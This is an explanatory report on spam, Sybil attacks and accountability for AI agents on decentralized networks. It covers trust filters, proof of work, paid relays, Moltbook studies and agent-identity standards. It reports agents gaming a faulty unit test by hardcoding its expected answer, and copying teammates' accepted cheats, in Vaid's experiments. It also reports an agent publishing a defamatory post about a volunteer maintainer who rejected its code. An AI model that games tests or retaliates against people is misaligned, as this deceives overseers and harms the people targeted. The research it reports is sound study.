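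*Scalable Moderation using a web-of-trust model* describes a test on real Freenet data with 16,000 identities and 200,000 trust links. An unoptimized prototype took an hour of processor time to add the links one by one, before calculating any scores.

A more serious weakness is that the formula doesn't divide a person's capacity among the identities they trust. If Ben gives 100 to each of 500 fake identities, they each get 40 points. But once Ana finds out and gives Ben a negative value, all 500 lose the points he gave them, so she doesn't need to find them one at a time.

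### Limits on a Sybil attack

Ben's 500 identities are an example of a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to gain influence or escape blocks. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that limits such attacks without a central authority, and *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) presents an improved version.

Both start from a map of trust between people. An attacker can create any number of false identities and link them to each other freely. But a link between a false identity and an honest user, called an attack edge, requires that user's agreement. If attack edges are scarce, even a million false identities connect to the honest part of the network at only a few points.

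The systems turn this into a test by sending messages along fixed routes. Each user randomly pairs incoming links with outgoing ones, so messages that arrive by the same link always leave by the same link. Routes that pass along a link in the same direction therefore stay together from then on. In SybilGuard, a user accepts a stranger if their routes cross and the stranger's key is registered at the crossing. Honest users' routes will usually cross. Routes from the false identities must pass through the attack edges, where they merge, so they reach few places where the attacker can register keys.

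The number of false identities that an honest user accepts is therefore at most about:

*accepted false identities = k × g*

Here *g* is the number of attack edges, and *k* depends on the system and on *n*, the number of honest users. It grows in proportion to √n × log n for SybilGuard and only to log n for SybilLimit. In simulations with a million honest users, *k* was about 2,000 for SybilGuard and 10 for SybilLimit. These values give the following limits:

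| Attack edges | False identities created | Accepted by SybilGuard | Accepted by SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 | About 500 |
| 50 | 1 million | About 100,000 | About 500 |
| 50 | 1 billion | About 100,000 | About 500 |
| 100 | 1 billion | About 200,000 | About 1,000 |

Once the limit applies, an attacker gains nothing by creating a thousand times as many identities, but can double the number of identities accepted by befriending 50 more honest users.

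SybilLimit does better mainly because it replaces one long route with many short ones. With *g* attack edges and *n* honest users, the chance that a route from a random honest user crosses an attack edge is at most *g* × (route length) ÷ *n*. For 100 attack edges and a million honest users, that limit is 20 percent for a route of 2,000 steps but 0.1 percent for one of ten steps. Some short routes will still cross an attack edge, so SybilLimit also caps how many strangers a user can accept through any one route.

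The results assume that attack edges are fairly rare. In the million-user simulations, SybilGuard's limit failed above about 15,000 attack edges and SybilLimit's above about 100,000. The honest network must also be well connected, so that a short random route can end almost anywhere in it. Yu and colleagues tested this assumption on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of scientific co-authors, and found that routes of 10 to 20 steps were usually long enough. But a close-knit group with few outside friends can look much like a cluster of false identities, and the guarantee leaves out a small share of honest users.

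Finally, a link has to represent real trust between two people. On Nostr, following someone takes one click, and the other person need not follow back. Nostr's clients also count steps instead of comparing routes, so these limits don't apply to them. If one of Ana's contacts follows a spammer's account, a two-step filter lets in that one account. A three-step filter also lets in every account the spammer's account follows, which could be a million. Ana might choose three steps to be kinder to newcomers, but then there would be no limit on how many of the spammer's accounts get through.

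A stricter rule can restore a limit on false members, but it makes joining somewhat harder for newcomers. Duniter is software for cryptocurrencies whose members certify each other, and it requires a new member to be within a set number of steps of enough well-connected members. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) proves that a group of attackers too far from those members cannot add any false members. The paper describes its general limit for better-placed attackers as "rather huge" and notes that the distance rule slows the network's growth.

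### Agents that earn their links

An agent called webauto-fable discloses in its Nostr profile that it runs on Claude Fable 5 and that a person in the UK operates it. It builds web tools and passes any tips to its operator. In one post it told a user that it had added a feature because of their report. Someone who follows the agent because it did this has a real reason to trust it, and a filter that lets its posts through is working correctly.

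However, the link also counts as an endorsement of whatever the account does next. Its operator could sell the key, change the agent's instructions, or have it follow a thousand other agents. Yu and colleagues warned that watching past behaviour is often not enough, because false identities can behave well at first and attack later.

Attack edges were not always scarce even before language models. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) examined fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. Defences such as SybilGuard expect false identities to cluster together. Before the study, researchers had tested these defences only by adding artificial clusters to real networks. Most of Renren's fake accounts had instead befriended ordinary users and had few links to each other.

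Agents mainly change the price an attacker pays for a link. Yu and colleagues calculated that false identities would need nearly 100,000 links to outnumber a million honest users under SybilLimit. A person who needed an hour of conversation to earn each link would have to work full-time for about 50 years. An agent at iLands spends an average of 23 cents a day. At that rate, 100,000 links would cost about $690,000 if an agent earned one a month, or $69,000 if it talked to enough people to earn ten a month. These rates of earning links are guesses, but they suggest that an attacker could buy friendships in large numbers.

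Thousands of trusted agents with separate owners are not in themselves a Sybil attack, but they become one if a single party directs them. A hosting company might be able to do that, as could anyone who broke into its systems. If 77,000 agents on one host each had two links in a network of a million people, they would have 154,000 links in total, well beyond what SybilLimit could handle.

Users can withdraw their trust when an agent starts to misbehave. On Freenet, one person's negative rating also affects everyone who gives weight to that person's opinion. On Nostr, an account keeps reaching users until enough people unfollow it, and many followers may not notice the change in its behavior.

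### Paying with computing time

A network can also require the sender's computer to do some work for every message, whoever sends it. Nostr's *NIP-13 Proof of Work* lets a relay or client require proof of this work. Every Nostr post has an ID, a long number calculated from its contents. The sender's computer adds a counter to the post and keeps changing it until the ID starts with enough zeros in binary. Each extra zero doubles the average number of attempts, so 20 zeros take about a million attempts and 30 take about a billion. The relay or client can check the result with one calculation.

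The sender also has to state the target in advance. Otherwise, a spammer who aimed for 30 zeros on every post would reach 40 by luck about once in a thousand posts, and could send those to people who demanded 40.

A phone that makes a million attempts a second needs about 18 minutes to reach 30 zeros, while a machine that makes a billion needs about one second. The rule therefore lets senders have someone else do the work, perhaps for a fee. This helps people with phones, but it also lets an agent with money buy the proof.

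Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea for email in 1992, long before Nostr, and Adam Back's hashcash later used puzzles like Nostr's. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They estimated that a spammer spent about a dollar a day to run a computer and would want another dollar in profit. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per email. At that price, a spammer could earn the two dollars by sending 2,000 emails a day, so each puzzle had to take at least 43 seconds to limit a computer to about that many.

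They also considered spammers who used hijacked computers. If a million such machines sent all the spam, keeping spam to 1 percent of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day.

| Aim | Limit per machine per day | Time per puzzle | Limit compared with average legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make spam unprofitable | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 33 times, or 8 after allowing for slower computers |
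| Keep spam to 1 percent despite hijacked computers | 250 | 346 seconds | 4 times |

Both limits were above the 60 or so legitimate emails that an average machine sent each day. But Laurie and Clayton had records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, and some sent far more than average. The two limits would have stopped 0.62 and 1.56 percent of them from sending their usual daily mail. Many people also switched on their computers shortly before writing, which left little time to solve puzzles. Measured by the hour, the limits would have inconvenienced 5 and 13 percent of customers.

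Back objected that the calculation ignored systems that require proof of work only when a sender first contacts a recipient. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that such systems might change the result but would add many complications. The figures showed only that proof of work was not a complete solution by itself. Back's objection applies well to Nostr, because clients already have a list of the people a user follows. They could accept messages from those people without proof of work and require it only from strangers, which would exempt most of the heavy senders Laurie and Clayton were concerned about.

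Requiring senders to solve a puzzle for each message would do little about agents. An iLands agent that spends 23 cents a day and sends five emails pays about 4.6 cents per email, so a puzzle that cost 0.1 cents to solve would add only about 2 percent. The 2004 calculation assumed spammers who sent thousands of cheap messages, but an agent can send just a few and spend more on each.

### Paying with money

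Some relays charge users a fee to post instead. Of the 712 relays that Wei and Tyson studied, 87 charged one, usually as a single payment. About 35 percent of those 87 charged less than 1,000 satoshi (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin), or about 45 cents at the time. Wei and Tyson thought such a small fee was meant more to keep out spammers than to raise money.

Unlike the Toot Wales fee, this one is due before the newcomer can post. It also puts a price on replacing a banned key, which is otherwise free. But the cost per message falls as the sender posts more, and after 1,000 posts a 45-cent fee comes to less than a twentieth of a cent each. A new iLands agent with three to ten dollars could pay for 6 to 22 such relays. Agents on Nostr can have money too, since tipping is part of the network, and the podcast episode *CD190* discusses agents with their own wallets and earnings.

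A charge for each message to a stranger would affect them more. At five cents a message, the iLands agent's cost per pitch would roughly double. To break even, it would have to sell a $25 commission to about one recipient in 260, instead of one in 540. A person who wrote to ten strangers a month would pay 50 cents. The charge could discourage agents that are unlikely to make enough sales, but not a sender who expects to earn more than ten cents per message or who is willing to lose money for political reasons.

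*the spam problem of bitcoin and unpermissioned broadcast networks in general* (2025) makes the broader objection that a rising price could drive out ordinary users first, because someone who wants to reach millions of people may value a post on an open network far more than someone writing to a friend does. The objection is most convincing when everyone pays the same price for every post, and less so if friends write to each other for free.

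In *The Price of Attention*, Voegtlin (2025) identified another problem with paid relays: other relays can't verify that a user has paid. He proposed that users pay a fee to Bitcoin's miners and attach public proof of payment to their posts. Each reader could then set a minimum fee for posts from strangers. People could also pay to promote someone else's post, which would help readers find good writing but let rich senders buy attention. Voegtlin acknowledged that miners would have a reason to spam relays that didn't require the fee, because they would profit if users had to start paying.

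The new Freenet charges for identities instead of messages. In *Introducing Ghost Keys*, the project complains that AI bots can shed a bad reputation by creating a new identity for free. A user who makes a small donation gets an anonymous certificate to show to others. The certificate shows that somebody paid, but not that a person is writing. An agent with money could donate too, but it would have to donate again after ruining its reputation.

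### Filtering returns to relays

In December 2025 Nostr's creator, fiatjaf (2025), wrote that relays were the right place to stop spam. He had built a relay that charged for access in early 2022 and said that from early on he had wanted relays to have "personalities". He complained about people who treated the network as a neutral store of data, put the same four relays into their apps, and invented complicated rules for clients to clean up the results.

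Another user, Five (2026), argued that relays should stop basic spam because clients can realistically filter only what they have already downloaded. Five still wanted clients to do the finer filtering by hiding strangers by default and offering a switch to show them.

Several relays now filter in this way. fiatjaf's program pyramid admits people by invitation. Each member can invite a fixed number of others and is responsible for them and for everyone they invite, and the administrator can remove a whole branch of invitations at once. PlebOne Relay is free and accepts posts only from accounts within a web of trust. *Advancements in Nostr Relays*, by Arvin and Tuma, says its operator reported "zero spam issues" after four or five months, though the relay had few users and may not have attracted a determined attacker. Another program, nostr-filter-relay, uses machine learning to label posts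 for hate speech, explicit images and other features, and lets each user choose which posts to receive.

When a relay does the filtering, readers don't each have to do it themselves, but who gets through depends on someone else's web of trust. A Nostr user who dislikes the result can change relays and keep the same identity and followers, which is easier than moving between Mastodon servers. Switching helps only if the people they want to hear from also use the new relay, or if their client still connects to other relays.

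Running a relay also costs money. Wei and Tyson estimated that donations did not cover the costs of 95 percent of free relays. About 20 percent of all relays were offline for more than 40 percent of the monitoring period, though paid relays were not much more reliable from day to day. If volunteers run the relays that filter carefully, those relays may close when readers have come to depend on them.

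Users who never choose a relay or a trust score rely on their client's defaults, which someone else chose. A new user follows nobody and so has no web of trust. Five suggests that the client start with a "bootstrapper account", whose connections stand in for the user's own until the user turns it off. Until then, whoever picks that account largely decides which strangers the user sees.

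## Moltbook and agent experiments: whether agents restrain one another

A web of trust relies on other participants to judge who deserves attention. On Clawstr, the participants were AI agents, and some argued that such filters made moderation unnecessary. Leaving oversight to participants would be more attractive if agents also restrained each other. On Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, researchers found that agents sometimes correct each other's posts, but the corrections had little measurable effect. In experiments published in November 2026, most agents copied a teammate's cheating once an automatic check had accepted it.

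### How Moltbook works

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post in topic groups, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw runs continuously on its owner's computer and wakes the agent at regular intervals, called heartbeats, to work through a checklist.

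An owner connects an agent to Moltbook by installing a file of instructions. This file tells the agent to download a checklist from Moltbook at each heartbeat and follow it, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). The agent reads the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next heartbeat. *When Agents Talk* reports that owners also write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Each agent therefore acts on instructions from both its owner and the site.

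One company runs Moltbook, stores every account and post, and can change the rules for everyone, so the site is not a decentralized network. The only decentralized part is the agents, which their many owners run separately. There are no other servers to move an account to or defederate from. Moltbook can show whether agents restrain one another, but it is poor evidence of how independent servers would cope with agents.

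Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr (Fortune, 2026). Within days, new terms of service made users responsible for everything their agents did, according to Digital Today. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026; revised October 2026) analyzed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

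### Votes and rules

The simplest way for one agent to discourage another on Moltbook is to downvote its posts or comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from roughly the first 40 days of the site. The posts had received about 3.16 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, and the comments had received 1,084 downvotes. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10 to 20 percent of all votes.

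The researchers used software to classify 2.5 million posts and comments, and it marked 28 percent as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The ten accounts that produced the most of this material together received about 80,000 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

The company's own rules had clearer effects. On 8 February it limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and their average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. But they still averaged 3.57 posts, above the limit, so the site probably did not enforce it strictly. On 14 February the instructions began to forbid cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum. Daily cryptocurrency posts fell by 83 percent, but total posting fell too, so their share of the forum's posts only fell from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. That share rose to 53 percent after further rule changes later that month.

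Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work on agents and gentle advice does not, but their own examples don't fit that distinction neatly. The cryptocurrency rule, as they quote it, was a sentence in the agents' instructions. Around 1 March the checklist told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 percent. Agents seem to have followed some written instructions quite well, especially those in the checklist. Moltbook's owner could therefore partly direct what visitors' agents did next, a power that no fediverse administrator has.

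### Agents that correct each other

In their April 2026 study, *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society*, Manik and Wang looked for restraint among agents by examining whether posts that told others to do something were more likely to draw replies advising against it. Their archive held 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents.

The study measured how directive each post was by counting matches with 38 word patterns, capping the count at ten. Some patterns covered general instructions, and others more sensitive actions such as running something on a computer. About 18 percent of posts matched at least one pattern. Fixed rules then sorted each comment into one of four types: affirmation, correction, hostile reaction or neutral reply.

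Corrections were more common on more directive posts. The odds that a comment was a correction rose by a factor of 1.136 for each standard deviation of directiveness (95 percent confidence interval 1.043 to 1.237), after accounting for correlation between comments on the same post. If a hypothetical 10 percent of comments were corrections on posts of average directiveness, the share would be 11.2 percent on posts one standard deviation above average and 14 percent on posts three standard deviations above.

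The effect is probably real, but it is small. At least 85 percent of posts in the archive had no recorded comment, so they could not have contributed to it. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), an earlier paper on the same archive, found that agents endorsed posts more often than they enforced norms and did not challenge most posts containing instructions.

The word patterns also don't distinguish good advice from bad. "Install this update" and "install this virus" would count the same, and an agent that discouraged a useful security fix would count as correcting someone. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they measure only the form of a post, not its morality, its intent or whether anyone carried out the instruction.

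### Whether a correction changed anything

To test for later effects, Manik and Wang first compared comments in the 12 hours before and after the first correction in a discussion. Across all usable discussions, the typical change was close to zero. They then looked only at the 32 discussions that had contained directive comments before the correction. In these, the average fell by 0.18 pattern matches per comment, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.01. The median fell by 0.23, and its interval excluded zero.

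Directiveness would probably fall even if corrections did nothing, because the comparison used discussions that were already directive, and an unusually directive stretch of conversation tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The comparison also pooled all commenters, so it can't show that the corrected agent behaved differently.

Another test compared an agent's first 5, 10 or 20 posts and comments after a correction with the rest of its writing. The posts and comments after a correction were slightly less directive, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The archive doesn't record what agents did outside Moltbook, so nobody can tell whether a warned agent ran the command anyway.

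Other research gives reasons to expect corrections to have little effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 percent of agents that started discussions never commented in them. These agents might have read corrections without answering, but the checklist did not tell agents to look for replies until about 1 March. The share that commented in their own discussions did not rise in the few days after that change that the study could observe. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents hardly adjusted their posts in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with.

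### How many of the agents were people

Some of the restraint on Moltbook may have come from humans. The security company Wiz examined the site within days of its opening, and its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, found that 17,000 owners had registered 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site could not check whether an account belonged to an AI, and a person could post as an "agent" with a simple web request. One owner could therefore have run both the agent that gave an instruction and the agents that approved it, in which case counting their opinions would be as unsafe as in any Sybil attack.

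Wiz also found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. It contained the secret key of every agent, and anyone with a key could post as that agent. Outsiders could also rewrite existing posts, which thousands of agents might then read as instructions. Moltbook fixed the security holes about three hours after Wiz contacted it on 31 January, but no public record shows who had used them before then. Researchers who study posts from those first days therefore can't be sure who wrote them.

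*The Moltbook Illusion* tried to separate agents from people by timing. An agent that posts on a schedule leaves similar gaps between its posts, while a person telling it when to post makes the gaps irregular. The study divided the standard deviation of each account's gaps by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours score about 0.18, and gaps of 0.5, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours score about 1.17. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, which the study took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8 percent scored above 1, which it took as a sign of human influence.

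The high scores could have causes other than human help. On 5 February, during the period studied, Moltbook shortened its heartbeat interval from a few hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for eight days and then every half hour for five would score 1.2 without any human help. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active lasting accounts and took this as evidence of scripts running in bursts. The most active account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too short for a person to produce.

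Nobody can reliably say how many Moltbook accounts acted on their own. This weakens any claim that the site shows an AI society regulating itself, including Manik and Wang's. Manik and Wang also describe Moltbook as "free from centralized moderation by design", although its owner set limits on new agents and the site marked about 10 percent of posts as spam.

### Vaid's experiments with cheating teammates

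Controlled experiments avoid these doubts because the researcher starts every agent and records what it does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments, each with a plan fixed in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code, one of which required a wrong answer. For example, if the task was to add two numbers, the faulty test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5, so correct code would fail it. An agent could cheat by adding a line that returned 5 for the inputs 2 and 2. The instructions forbade this and told agents that could not complete the task to stop and explain why.

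When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. After each round, an agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code. Software labelled code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats were labelled "accepted" and honest work "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest code.

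Some agents cheated without an example to follow: 33 percent did so in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record and no such sentence.

Agents on the same team might have cheated for a shared reason, such as an especially tempting problem. Vaid ruled out this explanation in a later experiment by planting the cheats. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra.

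Vaid's experiment is the largest and the most like a social network. It used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first of two problems reached 30 percent after three further rounds.

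No agent cheated on the second problem, so the spread of cheating evidently depended on the task as well as on the neighbours. Two problems are too few to show which tasks are risky. The total of 20,111 agents counts some agents once per round, and without the repeats there were about 12,400. About 80 percent of the total ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

### Why rejecting a cheat protected little

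Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it far more often when it was labeled accepted, but most still copied it when it was labeled rejected, so approval was not the only thing that spread cheating. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code instead of relying on the tests, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. The next 172 agents could still see the cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of those agents, about a third, cheated anyway.

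Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat shows agents what the group tolerates, and it gives them a method. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, while the cheat contained code that passed. Rejecting a cheat withdraws the group's approval but leaves the code visible, and agents could run the visible tests themselves to see that it worked. Vaid suggests that future research test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

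Unlike removal, a Bluesky warning label leaves the post in place for anyone who clicks through. That may be enough for a person who wants to avoid the post, but an agent that reads it may still pick up a working trick. Programming problems are a special case because the agent can run a test and see at once whether the trick worked. It has no such proof that a spammer's pitch works unless someone publishes the results, as iLands did when it celebrated agents that had found customers.

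Agents cheated less when they started with a clean memory. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 percent cheated. An operator can clear an agent's memory this way, but its peers cannot.

### Warnings from honest agents

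Vaid also tested something close to the corrective replies on Moltbook, and here peers did have an effect. An honest agent's message in the team chat named the faulty test and repeated the rule. Its success depended on where the warning appeared and whether the software had already accepted the cheat. All these results are for gpt-5.6-luna:

| What Vaid added | Label on the cheat | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
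|---|---|---|---|
| One warning in the chat | None | 54 of 84 | 18 of 84 |
| Two warnings in the chat | None | 61 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| An honest agent's note in the record | Accepted | 81 of 84 | 78 of 84 |

When a chat warning followed an accepted cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated, compared with 20 percent when the same warning was about an unlabelled cheat. In the large networks, warnings from the honest agents kept cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them.

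Vaid planted these agents, however, and a fixed prompt produced their messages. The experiments therefore show what effect a warning can have, but not how often agents would give one unprompted. Vaid cites a study in which agents reported a cheat to their group but lacked the means to stop it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, knew of no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the attack.

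### Voicing a norm and following it

An agent might warn a stranger on Moltbook not to run a risky command, yet run the command itself when doing so would help it finish a task. Manik and Wang could observe only whether agents voiced norms. Vaid measured whether agents followed them, and found that agents who had the rule in their own instructions often broke it after seeing another agent get away with breaking it. Neither study followed the same agents through both situations, so nobody knows whether agents that correct others are more likely to follow the rules themselves.

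Corrective replies on a site may still help a person or another agent who reads "don't install this" below a post, even if the post's author never returns. But Manik and Wang's results would not justify doing without moderators, since most directive posts drew no correction and the agents that received one did not measurably change.

Vaid's results suggest that participants can help if their warnings arrive early, reach everyone who is about to act, and come from more than one agent. They also show that participants can put each other at risk, because agents can learn bad habits from their peers' work. Whoever controls official approval has more influence than an honest peer. In these experiments an automatic check gave that approval, and Vaid recommends that such a check accept only work that passes tests the agents can't see. On a network with many independent servers, each server might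 give its own approval, and a careless one could undo the effect of warnings given elsewhere.

Agents' behavior also depends heavily on which models they run. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A group of only such agents might need much less supervision, but an open network can't control which models its members run. Knowing who made a model isn't a reliable way to predict its behavior either. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

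## Proposals to make an agent's owner answerable

The people who run an open network's servers can't choose which models its members use, but they could ask for someone to be answerable for each agent. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, who had no way to find out whose agent it was. Researchers and internet engineers have proposed several ways to connect an agent with a person or a company. Nearly all depend on the cooperation of the agent's operator, and the web standard now in preparation does not reveal who the operator is.

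### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. To save reviewers' time, the project accepted new code only from people who could show they understood it. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change anyway, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then looked him up online and published a post of about 1,100 words. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the post accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI and presented invented details as facts.

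About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. Readers who saw only the blog may not have known that the maintainers had reserved this task to help beginners learn. Blocking the agent would have hidden the post only from Shambaugh. He published a reply the same day. Matplotlib's maintainers could refuse the agent's code and ban it from their discussions, but they had no power over its blog.

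GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, could do more, because the agent ran its blog through GitHub too. GitHub bans defamatory content, and its terms of April 2026 let it remove such content or close an account. The terms require a human to create every account, and they allow accounts for automated work if the person who sets one up accepts responsibility for it. But that person only has to give a valid email address, and a real name is optional on a free account. Under rules like these, somebody is responsible for every agent, but the people an agent harms can't find out who, and GitHub may not know either.

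No AI company was in a good position to intervene. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw. The person who set it up later told Shambaugh that they had switched between models from several companies, so no company saw everything the agent did. This person came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder. They called the project a "social experiment", apologized, and denied ordering or reading the post. They usually answered the agent's questions with short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". They left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

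Outsiders can't check this account, because the only public records of the agent's activity come from GitHub. Shambaugh found from those records that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He later estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person was posing as an AI.

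While the operator was still unknown, Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed the agent to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would have proved control of the agent without revealing a name. He also called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and for platforms to enforce them. Nobody seems to have counted such attacks. In November Matias (2026) was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples, and expected both deliberate and unintentional harassment by agents to become more common.

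### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues, describes an identifier that shows whether an agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. A unique identifier could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. An attached "agent card" could carry further information.

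A model's name is too general to identify an agent's owner, since millions of people may use the same model. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) therefore propose an ID for each running instance, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 rather than the type of aircraft. In the implementation they explore, the company that runs the system issues the ID, and whoever the agent contacts can look up the information attached to it. They consider IDs most useful where an agent makes payments or contacts real people.

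If each agent had an ID, a server's administrator could report one agent to its host, and the host could find that agent in its logs and stop it without affecting the others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, compares this to an operating system restricting a single program. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could steal IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

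A registry could issue IDs for agents that have no host. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a permanent number and a public record of its name, model and version, human operator and publications. A journal could ask for the number when it receives a paper and look up the record. But the record is only as reliable as the registry's check on the operator's name, and other details can go out of date. For example, MJ Rathbun's model changed whenever its operator switched AI providers.

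### Permission from a person

An identifier doesn't show whether anyone allowed the agent to do what it did. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes a framework that lets a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a particular user, and that the user has given it the necessary permission. The framework builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons that let people sign in to one site with an account from another.

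Suppose Ana wants an agent to answer comments on her social media account:

1. Ana signs in with her identity provider, the company or organization that manages her login.
2. She approves a list of permissions. The agent may post replies, for example, but not send private messages.
3. The provider issues a token, a signed digital pass that names both Ana and the agent.
4. The agent presents the token to the server, which checks the signature and the permissions and records both names.
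5. If the agent misbehaves, Ana or the provider can withdraw the token.

Many agents now use their owner's login, so the server's logs can't show whether the owner or the agent wrote a reply. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends tokens that identify both the owner and the agent.

Giving an agent permission is much less than supervising it, however. If MJ Rathbun's operator had approved "publish blog posts", the attack would have been within the agent's permissions. The token would still have let Shambaugh ask about the operator, provided that the identity provider knew who its customer was. On the fediverse, each of the thousands of servers would also have to decide which identity providers to trust. South and colleagues point out that some identifiers work only within one provider's system, so agents that deal with outside servers need a second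 identifier that works across the internet.

### One signed request

The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on identifying bots in October 2025. Its main draft is by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Suppose a company that owns the domain agents.example wants its agent to open an account at a small server, social.example:

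1. The company generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its domain.
2. The agent submits the sign-up form. Its software adds three lines to the request: a signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the web address where the server can find the key.
3. The server fetches the public key, saves a copy and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the server knows that someone with a key published at agents.example signed the request. It can now record, limit or block that address.

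The agent gets its account and posts a false accusation about another user. The administrator wants to complain, but the agent's signature does not include a contact address. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public file in which an operator can describe its agent and, optionally, list a contact address. If the company has listed one, it can check the complaint against its logs and stop the agent. If nobody replies, the administrator can block agents.example on her own server, but the protocol gives her no way to warn other servers.

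The company could also dispute her evidence. The signature has to cover the name of the receiving server, but it doesn't have to cover the page or the text. Until the signature expires, anyone who sees such a request, including the administrator, could send the same server different text with the same signature. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. They also let the agent sign a fingerprint of the text, which would tie the company's key to the accusation, but they don't require it.

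Much of what agents do on social networks falls outside the IETF's Web Bot Auth project. Its charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers websites meant for people and excludes interfaces meant for software. An agent is therefore covered when it fills in a sign-up form, but not if it then posts through the software interface that Mastodon's phone apps use. When the agent's server forwards the post to other servers, it does not pass on the agent's signature, so an administrator elsewhere who receives a complaint has to ask the first server where the post came from.

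Only the company can revoke a stolen key, which it does by removing the key from its published list. Other servers may keep accepting the key until their saved copies expire, which takes a day with the setting in Meunier and Major's example.

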